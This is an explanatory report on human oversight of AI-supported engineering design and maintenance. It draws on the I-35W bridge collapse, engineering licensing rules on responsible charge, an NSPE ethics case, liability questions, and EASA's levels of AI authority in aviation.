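# Human oversight of AI-supported engineering design and maintenance decisions

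## Engineering and maintenance decisions, and where AI enters them

Engineering design turns a need, such as a road crossing over a river, into a description exact enough to build from. Maintenance keeps what was built fit for use through inspection, repair and replacement. Both involve a series of decisions. At most steps, somebody has to commit to an answer before work can continue, such as which concept to develop, how thick the steel should be, or when to take a pump out of service. AI systems now draft some of these answers. Most of the recent systems build on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can also operate other software. Human oversight means that named people can understand, check, reject, change or stop what such a system proposes or does.

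The sequence of engineering and maintenance decisions is much older than AI, and any oversight has to fit into it. The steps are much the same for an aircraft part, a chemical plant or a floating wind turbine. Bridges are a good example because accident investigators once reconstructed the whole sequence for one.

### One bridge, from requirement to repair

The I-35W bridge carried an interstate highway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis. It collapsed on August 1, 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. In *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the bridge's history back to the first contract.

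The owner sets the requirements. In October 1962 the State of Minnesota hired an engineering firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, to produce a preliminary report, checked calculations, and final plans checked by a registered professional engineer. The state also named the published design rules that the bridge had to meet. The firm offered concepts with two and with four trusses (frames of straight steel members) and recommended two because of cost, and the state chose two.

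The firm was responsible for detailed design, but the owner stayed involved. In March 1964 the state and the federal highway agency told the firm not to use a high-strength steel called T-1 in the main trusses. The permitted stress fell from 45,000 to 27,000 pounds per square inch, and the firm had to redesign every part for which it had proposed T-1. At the firm, one engineer worked out the joints and another checked the work. In a later version of the firm's procedure, the checker marks changes in blue pencil and the designer marks disagreements in green until they agree on a figure.

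The firm certified the final plans in March 1965, and the state approved them in June. Neither state nor federal reviewers checked the gusset plates, the flat steel plates that join the members of a truss, closely enough to find an error in them. Such a check was not standard practice.

After the bridge opened in 1967, decisions about it passed to the people who ran it. The state added weight by thickening the deck in 1977 and installing heavier barriers in 1998. State inspectors examined the bridge every year from 1971. In 2007 a contractor resurfacing the road needed somewhere to put sand, gravel and equipment. State policy did not specifically require contractors to ask before stockpiling materials on a bridge, but the contractor's staff had once asked a state inspector and taken the reply as permission. They piled the material over a joint whose gusset plates had been designed too thin,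 and the plates gave way that evening.

### What the drawings leave out

Approved drawings record what to build but seldom why. Design intent covers what a design is for and why its features are as they are, including purposes that the drawings do not show. The change of steel is an example. The state's main worry about T-1, the stronger steel, was that it came only in shorter lengths, so members would need splices. Longer members of the weaker steel could run straight through some joints and make them much simpler. The drawings give only the grade of steel, so an engineer or AI system later trying to save weight could have gone back to T-1, satisfied every stress limit, and undone what the state wanted.

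*Understanding Design Rationale and Intent through Natural Language Processing analysis* (Wyke and Lindhard, 2025) reviews 103 papers on the subject. It finds that writers outside construction generally reserve "design intent" for what the designer meant and "design rationale" for the reasons behind it, while the building industry often uses the two as synonyms. A reviewer needs to know both, so a term that covers both is more practical. The paper also notes that recording the reasons lowers the risk that a later change will defeat the intent. After the I-35W bridge collapsed, nobody could find the calculations for its main gusset plates, and the NTSB concluded that the design firm had never done all of them.

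### Three grounds for maintenance

A maintenance recommendation is a proposal from an AI system to inspect, repair, replace or leave alone a particular piece of equipment. It is usually based on a schedule, a measurement or a forecast.

Planners arrange preventive maintenance in advance to make breakdowns less likely. The simplest kind follows a fixed schedule. According to *A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026), planners have to decide when each task starts, which technician does it and whether that technician has the right skills. Because a fixed schedule ignores the machine's condition, a healthy pump can be taken out of service unnecessarily, or a fault can develop between two visits.

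In condition-based maintenance, somebody acts when a reading such as vibration, temperature or corrosion depth crosses a threshold. In predictive maintenance, they act on a forecast, often of remaining useful life, which *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) defines as the estimated time an asset is likely to operate before it needs repair or replacement. If the system also chooses the action, this is usually called prescriptive maintenance. The same review treats condition-based maintenance as a tactic within predictive maintenance. But the two are quite different for the person approving the job, because anyone can repeat a reading, while a forecast of failure is hard to confirm once a technician has replaced the part.

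The state used all three grounds on the I-35W bridge. Inspections followed a calendar. Inspectors scored the bridge's condition from 0 to 9, and from 1991 they gave the superstructure a 4, "poor". Because fatigue cracks had appeared in similar bridges, the state also commissioned studies of where cracking might cause a failure, and it set aside $1.5 million to reinforce 52 members. None of this work dealt with the strength of the gusset plates. A state inspection engineer reportedly noticed that some of them had bowed, assumed the bowing dated from construction, and did not record it.

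### Where AI comes in

AI systems now contribute something at almost every step, although the person who decides has mostly stayed the same.

| Step | Who normally decides | What AI systems now contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Owner or client | Reading written requirements and picking out constraints |
| Concept | Owner, from the designer's options | Generating alternatives |
| Detailed design | Design engineers and their checkers | Draft drawings, simulations, optimised dimensions |
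| Approval | Certifying engineer, then owner or public authority | Summaries and evidence for the reviewer |
| Operation | Operator | Interpreting alarms and unusual readings |
| Inspection | Qualified inspector | Organising inspection records |
| Repair | Maintenance manager or engineer | Recommended actions and draft work orders |

Much current work concerns agents, AI systems that plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that interpret design requirements and then work with the engineer's own drawing and simulation programs. For chemical plants, *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) points to systems that turn a written description of a process into a flowsheet and a simulation at a level comparable to expert engineers. The paper also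 gives a hypothetical example of optimisation, in which an engineer asks for 20% more capacity, agents propose coordinated changes to the plant, and separate engineering software tests them before the engineer decides.

In maintenance, *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent built using records from 11 chillers (machines that cool water). The agent matches alerts and odd readings to types of failure and recommends work orders. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, mentions more everyday uses in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, such as drafting reports and organising inspection records.

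Coordination between teams may turn out to matter most. When a plant replaces a pump, somebody has to update the piping diagram, the hydraulic calculation, the layout, the instrument list and the control logic by hand, and these often belong to different teams. Schweidtmann and Demeyer want agents to make these updates, using a single shared and version-controlled description of the plant. They also point out that agents cannot simply be added to present practice, because an agent that drafts a piping diagram within one tool cannot check whether it agrees with the simulation, and a reviewer can do so only by repeating the cross-checks.

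It is less clear how far this has gone in working plants. Ren and colleagues judge that industrial use is at an early stage and often tied to workflows that people set in advance. Schweidtmann and Demeyer report pilots with much faster design iterations, but Demeyer ran those pilots and owns a company that sells such software. They also concede that a workflow demonstration is far from a design ready for construction.

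### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three terms describe people's role in overseeing an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Human in command is broader because people decide whether and for what purposes to use the system, and they judge its effects over time. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list all three as ways to secure oversight, and AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives similar short definitions.

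A human in the loop and a human on the loop differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose a system writes work orders for the pumps in a plant. If no order goes out until an engineer approves it, the engineer is a gate, even if the approvals become routine. If each order goes out after two hours unless the engineer cancels it, the engineer is a switch. The plant manager who decides that the system may handle pumps but not pressure vessels is in command.

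On-the-loop oversight also depends on when the person can act. Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time, reviewing afterwards, and setting limits in advance. The length of the delay matters less than whether the person can still step in before the output takes effect. A planner who reviews the week's proposed orders on Friday, before any are released, can stop a bad one, but an auditor who reads the same orders a month later can only change how the system behaves from then on. Where a machine has to react faster than a person can, as in an emergency shutdown, only setting limits in advance still works.

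The term "human oversight" is used in different ways. Baum and Laux hold that in the legal sense, as the EU's AI Act demands it, human oversight is a form of being on the loop and requires a person who is actually ready and able to intervene. Most guidance for practitioners uses the term for all the arrangements above, and that wider meaning suits engineering, where the normal form of control is approval in advance. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to on the loop as confidence grows. An organisation will therefore have to decide more than once how much of a decision to hand over to the system, which is the system's authority level.

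An approval is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay alert to this bias. Schweidtmann and Demeyer list it among the risks of their own proposal.

### How engineering differs from other uses of AI advice

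Engineering errors can go unnoticed for decades, whereas people often find out fairly soon if AI advice on other matters was bad. The I-35W bridge collapsed 42 years after its plans were certified, and its thin plates held for most of that time. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a design, or the system that produced it, is sound. Engineering errors can also be harder to undo than software errors. Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that a software team can often withdraw a faulty release within minutes, "whereas a wrongly specified vessel may already be fabricated".

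Against that, many engineering errors yield to arithmetic. After the collapse, federal engineers took a basic method of the kind the design firm had itself used elsewhere on the bridge, and divided the stress that the design loads would put on each gusset plate by the stress the rules allowed. Anything well above 1 suggests a mistake. At the worst joints the ratio for shear, the force that makes one part of a plate slide past another, came out above 2: the plates had about half the resistance they needed. A still simpler rule said that a plate's free edge needs a stiffener if it is longer than 48 times the plate's thickness. For a half-inch plate that makes 24 inches, and the edge measured 30. (A stiffener would not have saved the bridge, according to the NTSB, but the breach was there for anyone to find.)

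A reviewer of an AI-produced design can therefore often check it by calculation instead of relying on whether it looks right. But the calculation has to cover the part that matters. After the accident, the investigators asked the state to calculate whether the bridge should have been able to carry the contractor's stockpile. The state found that it should have, because the analysis left out the gusset plates. Some qualities also can't be readily calculated. Experienced engineers can see at a glance that a piping layout will be easy to maintain, but find it difficult to write down a rule for this.

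Engineering also has professionals who are already obliged to answer for the result. In many European countries engineers have the authority to certify work in their field, and Engineers Europe holds that this responsibility is personal and that nobody can delegate it to a tool. North American licensing law uses the term "responsible charge" for the control and knowledge it demands of engineers. Inspection has its own qualification rules. In Texas, one way to qualify as a bridge inspection team leader is to hold a professional engineer's licence and have six months of inspection experience, among other conditions in *Federal Requirements*, from the state's transport department (TxDOT).

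AI advice enters a field that already has signatures, checkers and legal duties, which is an advantage over fields that have to create them. The I-35W bridge project had these safeguards too, but the engineer-in-training who designed the bridge's joints told the NTSB that he had sized the plates only for the forces along the top and bottom of the truss. He assumed that someone more senior would deal with the rest. The engineer who would have checked his work reviewed his own old timesheets and said that he had probably done only preliminary design on the project.

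## Who signs and who answers for the decision

The firm that designed the I-35W bridge certified the plans without having done all the calculations behind them. North American licensing law aims to prevent this. A state or provincial board licenses professional engineers, who sign final plans and stamp them with a personal seal. They may seal only work over which they had responsible charge, so an engineer who seals plans vouches for how he or she worked as well as for the result. When an AI system drafted the plans, it may be unclear whether the engineer had responsible charge.

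### Responsible charge, element by element

Until 2024, engineers in North Carolina could take responsible charge only of work by their own employees. Tripp (2024), the licensing board's lawyer, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that they can now also do so for work by subcontractors and other outsiders, but must keep records showing how they exercised that charge. The rule, in the North Carolina Administrative Code, does not mention AI, but *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) applies it to AI.

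The rule first requires that engineers have the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, and that they use it both while the work is in progress and when it is finished. An AI system can produce a complete drawing in minutes, so there may be no work in progress to supervise unless the engineer divides the job into stages. One way is to settle the loads and assumptions first, then the concept, then the dimensions, and review each before the system continues. The board also tells engineers to use only data they have verified and to allow no changes without their knowledge. If an AI agent fetches soil data from a shared folder by itself, somebody has to check that data before the design can rely on it.

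Full professional knowledge means the engineer is personally aware of the work's scope, needs, limitations and any special requirements. A summary by the system that drafted the design is a poor way to get this knowledge, because it will probably omit any requirement the system missed in the design. The board also tells engineers not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence, so a structural engineer may use it to design a beam faster but not to take on a drainage scheme.

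Engineers must also be able to answer questions about the decisions in the work in enough detail to show that they have mastered it. If a building official asks why a plate is 12 mm thick, the engineer cannot just answer that the system proposed it. The board goes further than the rule and expects the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. This is ordinary work for a single beam. But if an optimiser picked a pipe layout from thousands of candidates, nobody could repeat the search by hand, although an engineer could confirm that the layout meets the code. The board does not explain how close the reproduction has to be. Requiring the same layout would rule out much optimisation. A more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to reach an equally well-justified design by other means.

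The engineer accepts full responsibility and must prove that they were in responsible charge. An engineer who let the AI system work unsupervised will find that hard to prove, even if the design is good.

Tripp reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge that Stacey Smith, a former board member, wrote in 2016 with human staff in mind. Most of the questions also apply to AI, such as whether the engineer set the criteria and knows the capabilities and methods of whoever did the work. The question "Did you train the individual(s)?" fits poorly, since the user of a commercial model can test it but usually had no part in training it. The hardest question to satisfy may be whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand the details, because people often use AI to save time.

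The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) has long held engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's licensing board, maintains that this responsibility stays with the engineer, but asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm has produced.

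### The ethics case

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a US membership body. Its Board of Ethical Review judges sets of facts against the society's code. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* gives the board's opinion in Case 24-2.

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had two jobs for Client W. One was a report on an organic contaminant of concern, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site A had been observing for over a year. The other was plans and specifications for modifying that site's groundwater infrastructure. A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had relied on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts. B had just retired, so A used AI software to draft the report and AI-assisted drafting tools to produce the preliminary design. The drafting tools were new to the market, and A had never used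 them.

A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases that might have been copied. A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for site conditions. A sealed the report, although it was marked as a draft, and did not mention AI in either document. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client also found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

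The board considered three questions:

1. **Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check?** Partly. A was competent and had verified the content. But A had uploaded the client's information to an open interface without permission, which the board treated as tantamount to making it public, and had left out the necessary technical citations.
2. **Was it ethical to use AI for the design, given a high-level review?** Using the tools was not unethical in itself. Failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents was.
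3. **Did A have to tell the client?** No, unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The board compared A's check of the report to an engineer's check of an intern's draft, and was satisfied that the report had remained under A's direction and control. A's review of the plans was clearly inadequate, since the client noticed errors that A had missed. Even a flawless check of the finished plans would not have met NSPE's stricter definition of responsible charge, which requires the engineer to be involved in developing the design rather than only reviewing documents after they have been prepared.

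The two halves of the opinion are hard to reconcile here, because A reviewed both the report and the plans after the AI had drafted them. A had also supplied the information for both, and had refined the prompts for the report. The board distinguished the two cases by how thoroughly A checked the output. It said that for the design, A should have set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenged the recommendations, understood the output, and accepted it only once it met professional standards. An engineer who does all that is involved in the design from the start, so this is the safest course and satisfies both readings.

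The board was also inconsistent about disclosure. In its discussion, it reasoned that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work, but it concluded that there is no obligation to disclose.

The board drew on two older cases. In 1990 it had allowed engineers to seal work from computer-aided drafting systems, provided that they directed and controlled the work. In 1998 it considered an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM advertised as able to design any construction project by pointing and clicking. The board held that the engineer acted unethically by offering design services without experience in the field. Engineer A had the necessary competence but erred by not applying it to the plans.

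### What the licensing bodies require

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. Under it, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must check its output independently before relying on it. The statement has no legal force of its own. When the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated it to engineers in the state, the Board noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). North Carolina's guidelines carry more weight because they interpret a rule that already binds engineers there.

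The Canadian advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (Engineers and Geoscientists BC, 2024) gives the fullest account of day-to-day supervision, and Ontario's regulator has adopted it as a guideline. An engineer who delegates work must be actively involved in it before taking responsibility for it. If a subordinate used AI, the engineer must apply the same standard of care as if the engineer had used it. For a documented check, the engineer may need to note the make and version of the system, run a range of test cases through it and record the results. If the system's behaviour changes over time, the engineer may need to check it at each use. A separate professional must independently review any work that a risk assessment classes as high-risk.

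Alberta's regulator, APEGA, takes a lighter approach. Its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. The comparison works for assigning responsibility, but less well for checking results. An engineer who has validated a lookup table once can mostly rely on it because it gives the same answer every time, whereas some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs, as the British Columbia regulator warns.

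PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, has the strictest disclosure requirements of these documents. Engineers must tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences a deliverable, and must verify its outputs independently by traditional methods or professional judgement. They should also test a tool on problems with known answers.

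The two Canadian regulators differ on AI systems whose reasoning cannot be inspected. Engineers and Geoscientists BC advises against relying on AI for work with safety or environmental risks unless the engineer understands the processes and reasoning behind the output. Read strictly, this would exclude most large language models from such work. PEGNL accepts that fully verifying these models may be impractical and asks instead for closer professional oversight and independent review. PEGNL's approach is easier to apply, since an engineer can test a beam design without knowing how the system produced it, but it relies entirely on the review to catch errors.

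Engineers Europe's advice note, which has no legal force, recommends stricter controls for riskier uses of AI. Tidying up text needs a basic review. A technical summary or preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to cross-check it against known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical parts or formal sign-off needs formal verification and validation, traceable sources and independent review. Most AI uses worth overseeing in this field fall into the last group.

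| Guidance | Force | Telling the client about AI | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | None unless a state adopts it | No specific duty | Independent checks before use |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidelines on a binding rule | No specific duty | Engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC (also Ontario) | Advisory, drawing on binding bylaws in British Columbia | No explicit duty; consider sharing the risks | Documented checks; separate reviewer for high-risk work |
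| APEGA | Practice notice | No specific duty | Same diligence as for other software |
| PEGNL | Guideline; ignoring it can lead to discipline | Required if AI materially influences the work | Independent verification; extra oversight for opaque tools |
| Engineers Europe | Advice | No specific duty | Independent review for high-risk uses |

Engineer A's silence would therefore have breached the guideline in Newfoundland and Labrador, though NSPE's board saw no breach of its own code. Many clients may not mind either way. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of a trade association for US engineering firms, draws on 21 interviews with firms, public clients, insurers, lawyers and others. The public clients interviewed showed little interest in whether a firm used AI, and one said, "I care whether the answer is right." Disclosure lets clients object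 to their data going into a system or look harder at the result, but it doesn't improve a design if the client lacks the expertise or time to check it.

### Releasing an aircraft to service

Aircraft maintenance also ends with a signature, but one that covers less than an engineer's seal. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025) requires authorised certifying staff to issue a certificate of release to service on behalf of the maintenance organisation before an aircraft flies after maintenance. They must have verified that the organisation properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, following its own procedures, and must know of no non-compliance that endangers flight safety. The UK CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* gives examples of such dangers, including significant cracking of primary structure, electrical arcing and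 an overdue airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory safety instruction.

US airlines follow a similar rule. Under *14 C.F.R. § 121.709*, whoever prepares the release certifies that the work met the airline's manual, that an authorised person inspected every item requiring inspection, and that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy. The release also certifies that the aircraft is in condition for safe operation "so far as the work performed is concerned". The general rule on maintenance records (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) also limits the signature to the work performed.

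The arrangement in aircraft maintenance benefits the person signing. The organisation writes the procedures and authorises the staff, and the mechanic who releases an aircraft vouches only for a defined job. An engineer who seals a design vouches for all of it, unless a note under the seal divides the subject matter among several professionals.

The narrower signature leaves a gap when AI helps choose the work. Suppose an AI system analyzes engine data and recommends leaving a worn bearing until the next visit. A planner accepts the recommendation, and the work order covers only an oil change. The mechanic changes the oil and correctly releases the aircraft, because the release certifies the work ordered. Unless the wear is already known to be dangerous, nobody who signed has judged whether it was right to leave the bearing alone. An airline that uses such a system needs a named person to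 answer for the recommendation.

### Discipline, contract, negligence and product liability

"Who is liable?" can mean at least four things, and the answers differ.

Professional discipline concerns the right to practise. A board can act against an engineer who sealed work without responsible charge even if the structure is sound and nobody has lost money. PEGNL notes that only courts can decide legal liability, but its own disciplinary process does not accept software as a defence. Boards mostly hear of a problem when somebody complains, so a design error hidden inside a wall is unlikely to reach them until something goes wrong. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by an official of the North Carolina board, reports that the public brought 47% of that board's engineering cases and other professional engineers brought 21%. Severe penalties appear to be rare. Florida's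 board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice in the year to June 2025, suspended two licences and revoked none, according to annual figures published alongside Raybon's article.

Contract liability depends on what the firm promised. A couple of participants told the ACEC Research Institute that some infrastructure owners have begun to write AI clauses into engineering contracts, covering acceptable uses, confidentiality, disclosure or prior approval. A firm can breach such a clause even if its design is sound. The insurers surveyed for NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) warned firms against promising too much by accepting one-sided indemnities, which oblige the firm to cover someone else's losses, or contracts that demand more than the normal standard of care.

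Negligence is judged against the standard of care, roughly the care that a reasonably competent engineer would take in the circumstances. The lawyers and insurers the ACEC Research Institute interviewed said that an AI error becomes a legal problem when it influences an engineering decision without appropriate review. The standard can also change, and the institute expects that firms may one day have to explain why they did *not* use an AI-assisted check.

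Product liability applies to whoever makes or sells a defective product, and an injured person often does not have to prove carelessness. The supplier of a design tool could be liable under it, but legal systems differ on when software counts as a product, and they usually treat an engineering design as a service.

One accident can raise all four. Suppose an AI tool undersizes a relief valve, which releases pressure from a vessel, and the vessel bursts. The board would ask whether the engineer who sealed the design had responsible charge. The plant owner could claim that the firm broke its contract, and an injured worker could claim that the firm or the engineer was careless. If the tool was defective, its supplier might also face a claim. The engineer could lose the disciplinary case while another party pays most of the damages.

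Insurers have so far reacted cautiously. Most underwriters in the NSPE survey did not yet use AI as a criterion for cover, but they had started asking firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work. They also named errors from insufficient oversight, often by inexperienced staff in demanding roles, as a common cause of losses large enough to reach the policy limit. *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (Araullo, 2026) reports a separate poll of 15 leading US insurers, in which 73% planned modest rate increases. They cited AI along with rising claim costs and economic uncertainty, so the figure does not show how much AI alone is adding. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers quietly narrowing cover for AI in other lines, including cyber insurance and technology companies' errors-and-omissions policies. A firm that expects to recover its losses from a software supplier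 should therefore ask what insurance the supplier has.

In the ACEC Research Institute's interviews with engineering firms, every group held that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. However, the institute chose the 21 participants for their experience with AI and does not present their agreement as a measure of opinion across the industry.

### Is the signing engineer a scapegoat?

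Requiring an engineer to sign and accept full responsibility may simply give the firm somebody to blame. Suppose a system drafts in an hour what used to take a team three weeks, and the firm allows its engineer half a day to review it. The draft contains a subtle error that no competent person would find in that time. The engineer signs, the error causes damage, and under the rules the engineer is fully responsible. The firm keeps the savings, and the supplier cites its terms of use to avoid liability. Better systems could make this worse, since the ACEC Research Institute expects reviewers to face fewer obvious errors and more that look reasonable.

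Under the licensing rules, an engineer who has not had time to understand the work is not in responsible charge and must not seal it, so being given only half a day is a reason to refuse. In North Carolina, engineers who are overruled in a way that endangers the public must inform the employer, the client and any appropriate regulator, among others. An engineer who did everything a careful colleague would have done is not negligent just because an error got through. The mistakes in the plans in the NSPE case were detectable, since the client found them.

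This answer is legally sound but harder to act on at work. An employee who refuses to sign may lose the assignment to a colleague who will, and a junior engineer is in a poor position to tell a manager that the schedule is unlawful. None of the guidance above gives a minimum time for review. When PEGNL hears a complaint, it will consider what checks the engineer made, but it also holds engineers "fully responsible" for results and does not say what happens when a bad result follows despite good checks. The evidence on how many errors reviewers can realistically catch also matters here, because a duty to find errors that people cannot find does not protect anyone.

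The objection is therefore a good reason to give others duties as well, but not to abandon the signature, because without a named engineer nobody would have the legal standing to refuse.

Employers control the time, tools and training, so they are responsible for those duties. PEGNL already requires firms to set policies on approved tools and workflows, check the quality of AI outputs, audit their systems regularly, and provide resources and training. Engineers and Geoscientists BC requires firms to follow documented quality management processes. The ACEC Research Institute urges project leaders not to let schedule pressure compromise engineering judgement. A firm could do this by including review hours in the price of each job and letting the reviewer extend them without asking permission. If the review then takes longer than drafting by hand would have, the tool saves no time on that kind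 of work.

Suppliers know things about their systems that customers cannot find out alone, such as how they performed in testing and what changed in the latest version. Professional regulators have only limited authority over suppliers. APEGA requires licensed professionals who develop AI products to authenticate and validate them, but this applies only to individuals with a licence. PEGNL expects engineers to choose a reputable provider with documented limitations, which leaves the duty with the buyer. The EU's AI Act places some duties directly on providers. Elsewhere, a firm mostly has to impose such duties by contract, requiring test results, notice of new versions, prompt warning of known errors, and a share of the liability for defects.

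### One decision, divided up

The table below shows how these duties might be divided in an invented case. An AI system has read the inspection records of a small steel road bridge and proposes bolting new plates onto a corroded beam instead of replacing it. The engineering firm has set aside two days for the engineer who will seal the repair design and one day for an independent reviewer. A real contract or local law could divide the duties differently.

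| Who | What they answer for | What they should be able to show | How they can stop the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's maintenance manager | Choosing repair over replacement, and any traffic limits in the meantime | The loads and remaining life the owner asked for | Refuse to order the work |
| Bridge inspector | The corrosion measurements that went into the system | Where, when and how the inspector took them | Report that the readings are unreliable |
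| Signing engineer | The whole repair design, including the parts the AI drafted | A strength calculation for the plates, the bolts and the remaining steel, and the reasons for each choice | Withhold the seal |
| Independent reviewer | The quality of the second check | A calculation made without the AI system or the signing engineer's spreadsheet | Refuse to clear the design |
| Engineering firm | The choice of tool, staff training and the three days of review | Test results on beams with known answers, and a schedule that moves if either reviewer needs longer | Suspend use of the tool |
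| AI supplier | Defects in the tool, as far as law and contract provide | Documented limits, test results and a list of changes in the current version | Warn customers and withdraw the version |
| Contractor | Building the repair as drawn | Records of the plates and bolts fitted | Pause if the beam on site differs from the drawing |

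## How much authority to give the system

In the bridge repair, the AI system only made a proposal, and any of seven parties could stop the work. An organisation can also let a system act without approval, for example to release a work order or reschedule an inspection. The organisation then has to decide how much the system may do on its own, and a promise to keep an engineer in the loop is too vague to define that.

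The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, has developed a detailed scale of authority for aviation. The scale is based on who decides, who acts, and who can override, and these questions matter just as much in a chemical plant or a wind farm.

### EASA's levels

The scale comes from a series of non-binding concept papers that describe the evidence applicants should expect to need. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and only outlined Level 3. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds guidance on Level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August. The scale has also gained a Level 0 since Issue 02. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes sub-levels very similar to the earlier ones.

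The pump examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Example: pumps in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | No link to a decision | Nobody | No user deals with the system directly | Cleans and files vibration data |
| 1A: Human augmentation | A person | A person | The person can ignore the output | Shows that a bearing is wearing out |
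| 1B: Human assistance | A person, choosing among options | A person | The person can ignore the output | Suggests replacing the bearing this month |
| 2A: Cooperation | A person, or the system under that person's direction | The system | The person can check every decision and stop every action | Books the crew and parts once the planner picks a date |
| 2B: Collaboration | The person and the system share decisions | Both | The person can step in on every action | Rearranges the week's jobs while the planner watches |
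| 3A: Safeguarded automation | The system | The system | A person, when an alert calls for it | Schedules and releases all jobs, and calls the planner if something looks unsafe |
| 3B: Non-supervised automation | The system | The system | Nobody | Does the same with no planner |

A system moves from Level 0 to Level 1 when a user deals with it directly. Level 1A covers information, including predictions such as a forecast of remaining useful life. The system reaches Level 1B when it helps the user choose a course of action. It stays at Level 1B even if it shows only some of the possible options, or a single suggestion that the user can accept or change.

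At Level 2 the system can carry out actions. This applies even if a person made the decision, so a planner who approves a date and lets the system book the job is using a 2A system. Issue 02 is not quite consistent about Level 1. Its overview says that users carry out all actions at that level, but a later note allows some automatic action. EASA advises assuming the higher level in doubtful cases.

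The difference between 2A and 2B is authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The user has all of it in 2A, while in 2B the system has some and the two can redivide tasks as they work. At 3A the user can override the system only where safety or security requires it, and usually after an alert. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alarm sounds. Oversight then depends on the alarm, because without it the operator has no reason to check that drone.

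"Human on the loop" could therefore mean 2B or 3A, although a planner who watches every change has a very different job from one who waits for an alarm. "Human in the loop" covers 1A, 1B, and 2A when a person approves each step.

Issue 03 reportedly adds two kinds of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when alerted, and delegated oversight, in which a separate technical system imitates a watchful human. According to the blog post, EASA intends both kinds to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. That will be harder to argue for delegated oversight, since the Act refers to oversight by natural persons.

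EASA sets a system's level by the most it can do, and the level does not change from day to day. If an airline buys a system that can release work orders but tells staff to use it only for advice, the system is still Level 2 or 3. Removing the release function is a firmer limit than telling staff not to use it.

The level also does not show how bad an error would be. Aviation grades that separately with assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects are minor, and E, where there are none. In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning in parts graded A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only D. According to the blog post, Issue 03 relaxes the requirements by allowing the required assurance to drop one level for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall,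 but never where a failure would be catastrophic.

### Two maintenance examples

Issue 02 includes two maintenance cases that show how one model can be given several levels of authority. One case covers planning corrosion inspections according to how an aircraft is used, and the other covers finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images.

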